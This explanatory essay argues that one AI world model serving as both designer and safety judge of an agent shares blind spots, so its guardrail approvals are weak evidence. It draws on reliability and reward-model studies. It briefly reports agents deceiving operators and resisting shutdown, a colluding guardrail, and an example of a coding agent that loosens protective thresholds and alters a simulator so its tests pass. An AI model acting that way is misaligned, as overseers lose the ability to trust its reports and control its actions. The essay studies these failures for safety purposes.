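# Shared errors when one AI world model both designs an agent and judges its safety

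## How one model could both design an agent and judge its safety

An AI agent is a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as writing and running software, trading on a market or operating machinery. The people who build a powerful agent have to choose a design and establish that the result is safe enough to use. Some researchers hope that an AI that only makes predictions could help with both tasks. But if the predictor's model of the world contains an error, the same error can lead to a flaw in the agent's design and cause the safety check to miss it.

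Scientist AI is one proposal for such a predictor. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, leads the work on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that today's training methods, which reward AI systems for results or train them to imitate people, can produce agents that deceive their operators and resist being switched off. Bengio and his colleagues proposed building a system that explains the world without acting in it.

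### Theories, answers and no goals

The design centres on a world model, an AI's learned account of how the world works, which it uses to compute the probability of events. In Scientist AI, the world model consists of many competing theories, each a set of statements about causes and effects in ordinary or formal language. Each theory has a weight proportional to its likelihood multiplied by its prior. The likelihood is how probable the observed data would be if the theory were true. The prior favours shorter theories, halving with each extra bit of description, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Together, the weights form what statisticians call a Bayesian posterior.

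A neural network, which Bengio and colleagues call the inference machine, then takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. Ideally, this probability is the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories of a new drug survive the evidence. One has a weight of 0.7 and predicts a 1 percent chance of liver damage, and the other has a weight of 0.3 and predicts a 41 percent chance. The inference machine should then return 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.41, or 13 percent. That risk gives a cautious doctor reason to hesitate, even though the leading theory predicts a risk of only 1 percent.

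Nobody can list every possible theory, so the network has to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues would train it largely on cases simulated by the world model, because real data are scarce and the model can generate as many cases as computing power allows. This affects safety because any process missing from the theories will also be missing from the simulations, so the network will not train on it.

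The system is supposed to have no goals of its own. Its training objective depends on a fixed body of data and never on what happens in the world after someone reads its answers. Its only output is a probability, and it keeps no memory between questions.

### Where the two roles meet

A model serves as designer when people use its answers to decide how to build or train an agent, and as judge when they use its answers to decide whether the agent is safe enough. Bengio and colleagues list these as separate applications, but a model has both roles when someone uses it for both on the same agent.

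In its more familiar role as a guardrail, Scientist AI would judge an agent's proposed actions. It would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Under the plan for powerful agents, the same system would also evaluate the agent's behaviour during training, suggest safe modifications, generate artificial stress tests and flag dangerous edge cases, all before deployment. It would therefore help design the agent when it suggests modifications, and it would choose what the safety inspection covers because it writes the stress tests.

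Bengio and colleagues also suspect that strong guarantees require constraints on how the agent is made. As a starting point, they suggest turning a Scientist AI into an agent, together with its own guardrails. The conversion is simple in outline. A program queries the predictor for what an agent would do to reach some goal, takes the predicted action, and includes the new observations in the next query. The agent and its guardrails would draw on the same theories.

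In the most ambitious use that Bengio and colleagues propose, Scientist AI would help human scientists find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, meaning one more capable than any human, and, if so, how. They say the advantage over asking an ordinary agent is that "we would be able to trust it", whereas an untrusted agent might propose code with hidden back doors. They also call for serious adversarial testing of any proposed approach and keep humans in charge of the research. But their trust rests on the absence of a motive to mislead, and an adviser without such a motive can still be wrong about which designs are safe.

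Bengio's later statements bring the roles of designer and judge closer together. *Introducing LawZero*, the post that presented his nonprofit, describes a guardrail for untrusted agents and a longer-term aim of using the same foundation to design safe ones. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Bengio now believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. In the interview, Bengio also called it absurd to race to have today's untrustworthy models design their successors. He was objecting to untrustworthy designers, which doesn't rule out using a trustworthy model as the designer. Wiblin also mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be so solid in practice, or that it would arrive in time to matter.

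In its account of the near-term plan, 80,000 Hours describes the predictor as an "independent filter" attached to existing agents. The word "independent" fits when another company built the agent by another method, but it fits less well when the agent is itself made from the predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this second architecture. It puts whatever agency a system needs into openly written code around the predictor, and the predictor's own estimates of harm determine which actions that code may take.

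### An invented example in four steps

Suppose a power company wants an agent to manage the batteries in 50,000 homes. Each battery should charge when electricity is plentiful and discharge when it is scarce. The company's engineers consult a trustworthy predictor with no goals of its own.

1. **The hazard is missing.** In all of the predictor's theories, a home battery is too small to affect the grid. This is true of one battery. It is false of 50,000 batteries that follow the same rule, read the same signal and switch at the same moment, because together they move the signal to which they are responding. They can overshoot, reverse and overshoot again until protective equipment cuts the power.

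2. **The design is exposed to it.** The engineers compare an identical fast-reacting program in every home with a slower scheme that staggers the responses. The predictor gives the fast program a better chance of saving money and rates the two as equally safe. The engineers choose the fast one. The gap in the theories has done more than withhold a warning here, since it has removed the only strong reason for preferring the slower scheme.

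3. **The tests omit it.** The engineers ask for stress tests, and the predictor generates 10,000 scenarios with storms, broken sensors and false price signals. Every scenario places one battery on a grid that does not react to it. The agent passes them all.

4. **The verdict is "safe".** The engineers ask how much the agent would add to the risk of a regional blackout in its first year. The predictor puts the risk at 0.10 percent without the agent and 0.11 percent with it. They install the agent.

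The result is a false approval, a verdict of "safe" on an unsafe design. The engineers seem to have three pieces of evidence in the design's favour: a recommendation, a clean test record and a low estimate of harm. All three depend on the assumption that batteries do not affect the grid, so their agreement is little evidence that the assumption is true.

### Faults, failures and independence

Engineers distinguish a fault, a defect in a system, from a failure, the wrong behaviour that the defect causes on some input. A fault can go unnoticed for years if no input triggers it. In the example, the predictor's fault is that it omits the interaction between batteries. This causes no failure when someone asks about a single house, but it causes separate failures when the engineers compare designs for 50,000 houses, ask for tests, and ask about blackouts. The agent has its own fault, the identical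 fast rule, and the blackout would be the resulting failure.

A common-mode failure occurs when two or more parts fail in the same way from one shared cause. Its opposite, failure independence, means that one part's failure does not change the probability that another fails. If D is a failure in the designer role and J is a failure in the judge role, independence requires P(J | D) = P(J). In the battery case, P(J | D) is much higher than P(J). Once the predictor has recommended the fast program because its theories lack the interaction, the engineers should expect it to approve the program too.

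Bengio and colleagues illustrate the importance of this condition in the 2026 paper by imagining the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm would require it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of candidate predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer the number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. They are right to be cautious, because a predictor whose theories contain no way for slow, flattering encouragement to hurt a user could approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason, and the multiplication would then be no guide to the risk.

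### Slips and blind spots

Not every mistake by the predictor would pass from design to inspection in this way. A slip is an error in carrying out a task that is wrong by the model's own theory. Suppose that the predictor's theories did include the interaction between batteries, but the neural network gave a quick answer that put the risk of a blackout at 0.11 percent, when a full calculation from those theories gives 20 percent. The system would already contain the information needed to correct the answer. A longer calculation, a differently worded question or a request for the reasoning could expose the conflict, although experiments are needed to establish how often language models catch their own mistakes in practice.

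A blind spot is a hazard that the world model cannot represent or to which it gives far too low a probability. When there is a blind spot, a longer calculation brings the network closer to the wrong number. Bengio and colleagues promise that more computing power will bring the network's answers closer to a unique correct probability, but they define that probability as correct "according to the world model". If the theories include no effect of batteries on the grid, the correct answer by that definition is 0.11 percent.

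They acknowledge that the search for theories can leave such gaps, comparing it to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Each mountain is a family of good theories, and the person can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot on the map. They would therefore give the system every existing scientific theory as a hypothesis to weigh. This would probably help in the battery example, since electrical engineers know about synchronised loads. It offers less protection against hazards that no one has yet described, which one would most expect from a superintelligent agent. The proposal's general defence against overconfidence is to keep many theories rather than one, but that works only if at least one of them includes the hazard.

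The distinction also affects the value of a second check. When the stakes are high, Bengio and colleagues would guard one Scientist AI with another instance of the same framework, which they describe as adding redundancy. The second instance can help by answering a question that the first did not address, such as whether publishing an election forecast would sway the vote. But if it has the same theories and receives the same question about batteries, it will return the same answer, because the design requires identical queries to yield identical results.

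### Honest error, deception, collusion and noise

Most of the argument for Scientist AI concerns a different danger, deception, in which a system's statements differ from its own estimates to bring about some outcome. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the newer paper, presents the design as a remedy for systems that quietly become goal-directed. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a predictor may withhold knowledge but will not lie, and that people can trust it when it expresses high confidence. An investigator who suspects deception can look for a more accurate estimate inside the system, but in the battery case the system has none.

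Shared error differs from collusion, which requires at least two systems to coordinate towards some end, as when a guardrail deliberately lets an agent's harmful action through. The battery agent and its judge can produce the same outcome without signals or a common aim, because they come from the same model. Shared error also differs from random noise, which scatters estimates around the right value, so that the average of many is close to it. Averaging even a hundred estimates that share a blind spot doesn't remove the error, because they are all wrong in the same direction.

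Bengio and colleagues define honest answers as calibrated and free of strategy, but allow them to be wrong. The posterior can mislead because of insufficient data, a bad prior or theories of the wrong form. Such an error would carry over into their guardrail, which compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), with and without a proposed action and blocks the action if the increase reaches a set threshold. For the battery agent, the predictor puts the risk of harm at 0.10 percent without the agent and 0.11 percent with it, an increase of about 0.1 in log-odds. If the real risk with the agent is 20 percent, the true increase is about 5.5. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would approve an agent that it would have blocked if the predictor had been accurate.

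Their main theorem does not rule out this error. It bounds the chance that training produces a "dangerous" predictor, but it measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than by the actual state of the world. If the data never revealed the interaction between batteries, the ideal posterior lacks it too, and the blackout does not make a predictor "dangerous" if it matches this posterior perfectly. Bengio and colleagues write that whether the posterior adequately recognises the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems". Their argument also excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and they leave the safety case for agents built on top of the predictor to future work.

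## Probability models of shared failure

A false approval requires the designer to fail (D) and the judge to fail (J) on the same agent. Its probability is P(D) × P(J | D), which reduces to the product rule, P(D) × P(J), if the two failures are independent.

Suppose that 2 percent of a company's designs are unsafe and that its judge misses 5 percent of unsafe designs. By the product rule, false approvals make up 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent, of all designs. Nobody has measured these percentages for an AI that both designs and judges, but hypothetical values are still useful for showing how much the result changes when the two failures have a common source. Reliability engineers have studied this problem for decades in pumps and software.

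### The value of an approval as evidence

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 designs, 2,000 are unsafe. If failures are independent, the judge approves 100 of the unsafe designs. If it also approves all 98,000 safe ones, the probability that an approved design is unsafe is 100 / 98,100, or about 0.1 percent, down from 2 percent before the judge's review.

The same result follows from odds. An approval divides the odds that a design is unsafe by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the judge approves a safe design divided by the probability that it approves an unsafe one. Here the ratio is 1 / 0.05, or 20. A second independent approval would divide the odds by 20 again, leaving about 5 unsafe designs among about 98,000.

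This repeated multiplication makes independence appealing to engineers who have to show that a system almost never fails. In N-version programming, several teams write programs separately from one specification, and the system runs them together and takes the majority output. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three such programs that each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two or more programs fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system has roughly a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 percent.

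Testing can't easily show which figure is right. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would probably still reveal no joint failure, and the engineers might take this to confirm that the programs were independent.

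### The beta factor

The simplest way to allow for shared errors is to add a beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its backup. The model assumes that a constant fraction of failures has a shared cause and that every component in the group fails whenever a shared cause occurs, according to *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), Pickard, Lowe and Garrick's manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the power industry.

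A reactor has two pumps, either of which can cool it, and each fails on 1 percent of demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 0.01 percent of demands. If shared causes account for a tenth of each pump's failures (β = 0.1), those causes alone disable both pumps on 0.1 percent of demands, ten times as often. Adding a third pump of the same kind doesn't reduce that 0.1 percent, because the shared causes disable it too.

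To apply the model to AI, let β be the fraction of unsafe designs that stem from a blind spot the judge shares, and let m be the fraction of other unsafe designs that it misses. Then:

P(false approval) = P(unsafe) × [β + (1 − β) × m]

If 2 percent of designs are unsafe, 30 percent of those come from the shared blind spot (β = 0.3), and the judge approves 5 percent of the rest (m = 0.05), then false approvals make up 0.02 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05), or 0.67 percent, of all designs. The product rule gives 0.1 percent, which is nearly seven times lower. Of 100,000 designs, 2,000 are unsafe, and the judge approves all 600 that come from the blind spot and 70 of the other 1,400.

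An approved design is now unsafe with probability 670 / 98,670, or about 0.68 percent. Approval divides the odds that a design is unsafe by about 3 instead of 20. If the judge also rejected a tenth of the safe designs, its approval would be slightly weaker evidence of safety, because unsafe designs would make up a larger share of those it approved.

Repeating the check helps very little. Suppose, generously, that each new check by the same judge catches 95 percent of the remaining unsafe designs outside the blind spot. A second check reduces false approvals from 0.67 percent to about 0.60 percent of all designs, and further checks cannot reduce them below 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6 percent. The second approval divides the odds that an approved design is unsafe by only 1.1. Any number of approvals together can divide these odds by at most 1 / β, which is about 3.3 here.

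The same limit applies when a second instance of Scientist AI answers the same question from the same theories. It also remains if the judge gets better at detecting hazards it already understands. If m fell from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, 0.61 percent of designs would still be falsely approved. Keeping m at 5 percent but reducing the shared fraction from 30 to 10 percent would lower that figure to 0.29 percent.

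A company could easily mistake m for the judge's overall miss rate. It might test the judge on 1,000 designs with planted hazards and find that the judge misses 50. If the predictor helped choose those hazards, or if they all came from a list that its theories already covered, the 5 percent miss rate would apply only to the 1,400 designs outside the blind spot, not to the other 600. The judge's true miss rate on this designer's unsafe designs would be 33.5 percent.

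The assumption that β is constant is also doubtful. Littlewood (1996) pointed out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that the usual ways of making components more reliable may leave shared faults untouched, in which case β rises as the components improve. Suppose that better engineering removes 1,000 of the 1,400 unsafe designs that don't come from the blind spot. The designer then produces half as many unsafe designs as before, but 60 percent of them come from the blind spot. False approvals fall only from 0.67 to 0.62 percent, and an approval divides the odds that a design is unsafe by only 1.6. A predictor that makes fewer errors outside its blind spot is therefore safer overall, but its approval of its own designs is weaker evidence that they are safe.

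For hardware, Littlewood cites a 1981 review with some data for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. He also gives the review's example of a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail on as many as 18 demands in 1,000. With a realistic allowance for shared causes, the limit drops to about 5 in 1,000. Nobody has a comparable range for AI designers and judges, so the β of 0.3 in the AI example is only an illustration.

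### Why separate development is not enough

The obvious remedy is to have a different team build the judge, but this doesn't guarantee that the two teams' mistakes will be independent, even if the teams never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

Two similar coins can illustrate shared failure. Each has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. The condition is picked at random, and both coins are tossed under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, the probability of two tails would be 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 0.26. The coins don't affect each other, but if one lands tails, the condition is more likely to be the one that favours tails, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too.

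For software, the input takes the place of the condition. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a randomly chosen developer's program fails on input x. If two developers work separately, their programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Nobody knows which input will arrive next, so the overall probability of joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Rearranging that definition gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

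P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs. The first term on the right is the product rule's prediction. The second is the variance of difficulty, which can't be negative, so the product rule underestimates the joint failure rate unless every input that occurs is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee considered equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

Difficulty depends on the developers as well as the input. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate this with an invented task with five possible inputs and four possible programs. They calculate the difficulty of each input as the probability that a team writes a program that fails on it. If teams changed their methods, the probability of each program would change, and so would the difficulties. In the example, a single program fails on 0.58 percent of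 demands and a pair fails together on 0.37 percent, whereas the product rule predicts 0.0034 percent.

The same mathematics can describe theories of safety. A theory fails on a situation if it predicts no serious harm when serious harm would follow. For simplicity, suppose that each agent's safety depends on one situation. The designer produces an unsafe agent if the designer's theory fails on that situation, and the judge wrongly approves the agent if the judge's theory also fails on it.

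Suppose 99 percent of situations have a difficulty of 0.001, and the other 1 percent, perhaps those in which thousands of agents react to one another, have a difficulty of 0.5. The average difficulty is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006, so one theory fails on about 0.6 percent of situations.

Suppose the designer and the judge each fail with probability 0.001 in 99% of cases and 0.5 in the other 1%, which averages to about 0.006. If their failures were fully independent, the chance that both fail would be the square of this average, about 0.000036. If they use separately developed theories but find the same cases hard, the chance is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 0.0025, which is about 70 times higher. If they share one theory and the judge misses exactly what the designer missed, the chance that both fail is the same as the chance that one does, about 0.006.

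About 83 percent of the designer's failures occur in hard situations, although only 1 percent of situations are hard. When the designer fails, the judge is therefore probably facing a hard situation, in which it has an even chance of failing too. The probability that the judge fails given that the designer has failed, P(J | D), is about 0.42, compared with an overall failure probability, P(J), of about 0.006. A separate theory therefore removes a little over half of the false approvals, while a company using the product rule would expect it to remove more than 99 percent.

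Suppose the judge approves every safe design. If its theory is separate from the designer's, its approval divides the odds that a design is dangerous by about 2.4. Its approval doesn't change those odds if it has the designer's theory and misses exactly the same situations.

Adding more separately developed judges would reduce false approvals, but slowly. If every judge has to approve, false approvals fall from 0.0025 to about 0.00125 with two judges and about 0.0006 with three. Each new judge only halves the figure because hard situations account for nearly all of it. If errors were independent, each new judge would reduce it 167-fold.

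Eckhardt and Lee found that adding programs also brings slow improvement when the programs vote. In one hypothetical population, a single program fails on 0.02 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but when inputs vary in difficulty, it takes 17. On inputs that more than half of developers get wrong, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely. In another of their examples, the failure probability can't fall below 5 in a million however many programs vote.

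All of these results are averages over teams chosen at random from a population. Any two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs or have identical faults. Eckhardt and Lee compared drawing conclusions from one pair to calling a coin biased after it lands heads twice. A company has to rely on a particular designer and judge, so it can't assume that its own pair matches the average.

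### Deliberately different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the teams all come from the same population, and any differences between their programs arise by chance. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods on purpose. For example, a manager might require different programming languages or ways of testing.

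Each method now has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. The two programs still fail independently on any given input, so the probability that both fail on input x is θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and then two programs can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. If both methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance becomes the variance of that function, which cannot be negative, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

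Suppose methods A and B each find 1 percent of situations hard, with a difficulty of 0.5, and the rest easy, with a difficulty of 0.001. If their hard situations never overlap, the chance that both fail is about 0.000011, less than a third of the product rule's 0.000036. If they share half of their hard situations, the chance is about 0.00126, 35 times the product rule's figure. The covariance becomes positive once more than 1 percent of the situations that are hard for one method are also hard for the other, so even a slight overlap removes the advantage.

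*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that, in experiments on programs for a reactor protection system, certain faults in one program only ever produced a 1 where the answer should have been 0. Faults in a similar function of another program only ever produced a 0 where the answer should have been 1, so these faults could never make both programs wrong on the same input. A safety judge whose mistakes always exaggerated danger could provide similar protection. It would never agree with an overconfident designer that an unsafe design was safe, but it would reject some good designs.

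Bishop also defines a dependency factor, the actual rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence predicts. A factor of 1 means independence, and a higher one means that failures coincide more often than the product rule predicts. For the hypothetical theories of safety, where one theory fails on 0.6 percent of situations, the results are as follows:

| Designer and judge | Chance that both fail | Dependency factor |
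|---|---:|---:|
| Independent failures | 0.000036 | 1 |
| One theory in both roles | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Separate theories, same method | 0.0025 | 70 |
| Different methods, half of hard situations shared | 0.00126 | 35 |
| Different methods, no hard situations shared | 0.000011 | 0.3 |

Using different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. The average of (θA − θB)² can't be negative, and expanding the square shows that a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair. So if a company has no reason to prefer two A theories to two B theories, it should choose one of each. Littlewood illustrates this with hypothetical records of two types of hardware component. A mixed pair fails with an estimated probability of 0.066, compared with 0.091 and 0.076 for the two matched pairs. The mixed pair is the best choice, but its failure probability is still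 more than twice the 0.029 that independence would give.

The advantage depends on the quality of both methods. If method B is much worse than A, a mixed pair may fail more often than two A components, because B's extra failures outweigh the benefit of using different methods. Littlewood also warns that negative covariance may be very rare in practice. An unusual judge is therefore useful only if it is also reasonably accurate. A company would need evidence of how the judge's failures correlate with the designer's before assuming that they offset each other.

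### From programs to theories of safety

Software engineers can at least imagine a population of teams writing programs for the same task, but they rarely have enough programs to measure how difficult an input is. Littlewood and colleagues point out that this would require running many separately written programs on that input. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs for their experiment. A company using Scientist AI might have only one or two comparable world models, and these might have learned from much the same data.

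Shared data could make separate development even less useful than in the worked example. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, almost every theory trained on them may fail in the situations where that hazard matters. If the difficulty of the hard situations rises from 0.5 to 1, a second theory misses 91 percent of what the first one missed. Testing can also make theories more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses a trade-off in software, where debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. If developers correct two world models with the same known accidents, both may improve on those accidents but still fail on the same other ones.

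It is also harder to tell when a theory of safety has failed. Engineers can check whether a program's output is acceptable if they have a complete enough specification. But a predictor gives a probability, such as the 0.11 percent risk of a blackout in the battery example. A year without a blackout doesn't show that this figure was accurate, because a real risk of 20 percent would produce the same result four times out of five. The company might learn that an approved design was unsafe only when the accident happened, which makes β very hard to estimate from experience.

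N-version programs all do the same job, but a designer and a judge may answer different questions, so the judge may catch a designer's mistake. The figure of 0.006 for one theory in both roles is therefore an upper limit. It applies when the judge misses everything the designer missed, as it would if the theory had a blind spot.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of which faults a program contains. This is plausible for flight software, since the weather doesn't depend on a programmer's mistakes, but less plausible for an agent whose design determines which situations it will meet. The fast battery program, for example, makes synchronised switching a daily event instead of a rare one. Hard situations might make up 1 percent of cases across all possible designs but a much larger share of the cases met by the design that the predictor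 recommends.

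## What happens when the judge's own scores select the design

The beta factor and the difficulty function both describe one design that a judge accepts or rejects. But engineers usually compare many designs and keep the one with the best predicted result. If the model that makes those predictions also judges the winner, the judge repeats the designer's errors because both rely on the same theory. Selection also makes the error in the winner's score larger than average, because the top score tends to go to a design that is good and that the model also overrates.

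### The best of 100 candidates

Suppose a company has 100 candidate designs for an agent. Each has a true safety, X, and the model gives it a score of X + Z, where Z is the model's error. X and Z are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is unbiased, since its errors average zero across all designs. The company picks the design with the highest score.

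1. Variances of independent variables add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.414.
2. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.508 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 2.508 × 1.414, or 3.55.
3. Safety and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so on average each makes up half of any score. The winner's expected safety is 1.77, and its expected error is also 1.77.

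Selection helps, because the winning design has an expected safety of 1.77, compared with 0 for a design picked at random. But the winner's score is 3.55, twice its expected safety. If the company asks the same model to rate the winner again, the score will still be 3.55, because the model will make the same error. A judge whose errors are independent of the first model's would give it 1.77 on average. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second judge would give it 2.66 on average.

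More candidates mean a safer winner and a larger error:

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Expected true safety | Expected error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

If the company needs a true safety of at least 1, about 16 percent of winners chosen from 100 candidates fall short. The model that selected them would almost never reject one, because it would do so only if all 100 candidates scored below 1, which happens about once in a trillion trials. An independent judge with errors of the same size would reject about 65 percent of the substandard winners and about 20 percent of the adequate ones.

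The even split between safety and error comes from their equal variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal variables. With both means at zero, the expected true value of an option with score s is:

E[X | s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the model's errors had a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the winning score would be real.

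Normally distributed errors are rarely very large, but a blind spot can produce a few huge ones. Suppose the model overrates 1 percent of designs so badly that any of them would outrank every sound design. The highest-scoring of 100 random designs then has a 63 percent chance of being one of these (1 − 0.99^100), and the highest-scoring of 500 has a 99 percent chance. A company could therefore test the model on random designs, find it right 99 times out of 100, and still get a dangerous design from almost every large search.

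### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in decision analysis. It shows that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than estimated on average.

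The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a consultant found a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported, even though the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time. The disappointment nearly vanishes only when the values are about three units apart.

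Their remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates how much the options really vary and how noisy the estimates are, then pulls each estimate towards the average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who co-wrote a similar paper, notes that both papers used this method. In the best-of-100 example, it would halve every score, so the same design would still win, but with a rating of 1.77.

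This is a serious point in favour of Scientist AI, because its answers are supposed to be Bayesian posteriors, which should already include the correction. If the posterior came from the right prior and the right set of theories, the highest-rated design would on average be as good as its score. But the size of the correction depends on the model's assumed error. If the assumed standard deviation were 0.5 when the true value was 1, the model would multiply each score by 0.8 and rate the winner at 2.84 instead of 1.77. It would make no correction for a hazard missing from every theory. In the battery example, the 0.11 percent risk of a blackout was already an average over all the predictor's theories.

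### Planners that exploit a learned world model

A planner is a program that simulates the results of many possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. When it uses a learned world model for the simulation, the planner can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, according to *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Their hypothetical example is a robot whose world model loses track of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot may not have time to stop.

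A planner could make the battery company's mistake worse. Suppose it searched through 10,000 control programs with different reaction speeds. In the predictor's theories, faster reactions save more money and never destabilise the grid, so the search would move towards the fastest and most closely synchronised program, where the hazard missing from those theories is greatest. The planner would select this program for its predicted savings, without needing any information about the hazard.

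Wang and colleagues point out that an agent trained on imagined experience may keep the world model's biases after it stops consulting the model. They write that when a world model is instead used to evaluate an agent, the result's value as evidence depends on the evaluator's independence. They also list shared representations and data as a source of common-mode failure in systems that combine prediction with action or evaluation.

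### Over-optimised reward models

The most detailed measurements of how selection favours a judge's errors come from studies of reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers use its scores to train a chatbot or to choose among its answers. Although these scores measure preference rather than an agent's safety, developers are still optimising against an imperfect judge.

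Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, or by reinforcement learning, which trains the chatbot to raise that score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

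For best-of-n, the gold score followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the selected answers differ from the chatbot's original ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α / 2β, and beyond d = α / β the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

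Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and strong selection then produces answers that are far too long. An unusual agent design could likewise fall outside a world model's training data.

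Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and a weaker decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a chatbot on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

More training data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they measured the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the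 exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues also proved, in a simplified model, that the amount of data caps the true gain, however hard developers optimise. They compare the process to choosing among independent normal variables with noisy feedback, which is close to the best-of-100 example.

So far, only theory shows how bad the outcome can get. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a very capable agent that maximises a fixed, imperfect objective produces a catastrophe. In their example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The paper also proves that mild optimisation of a suitable imperfect objective can do better than no optimisation.

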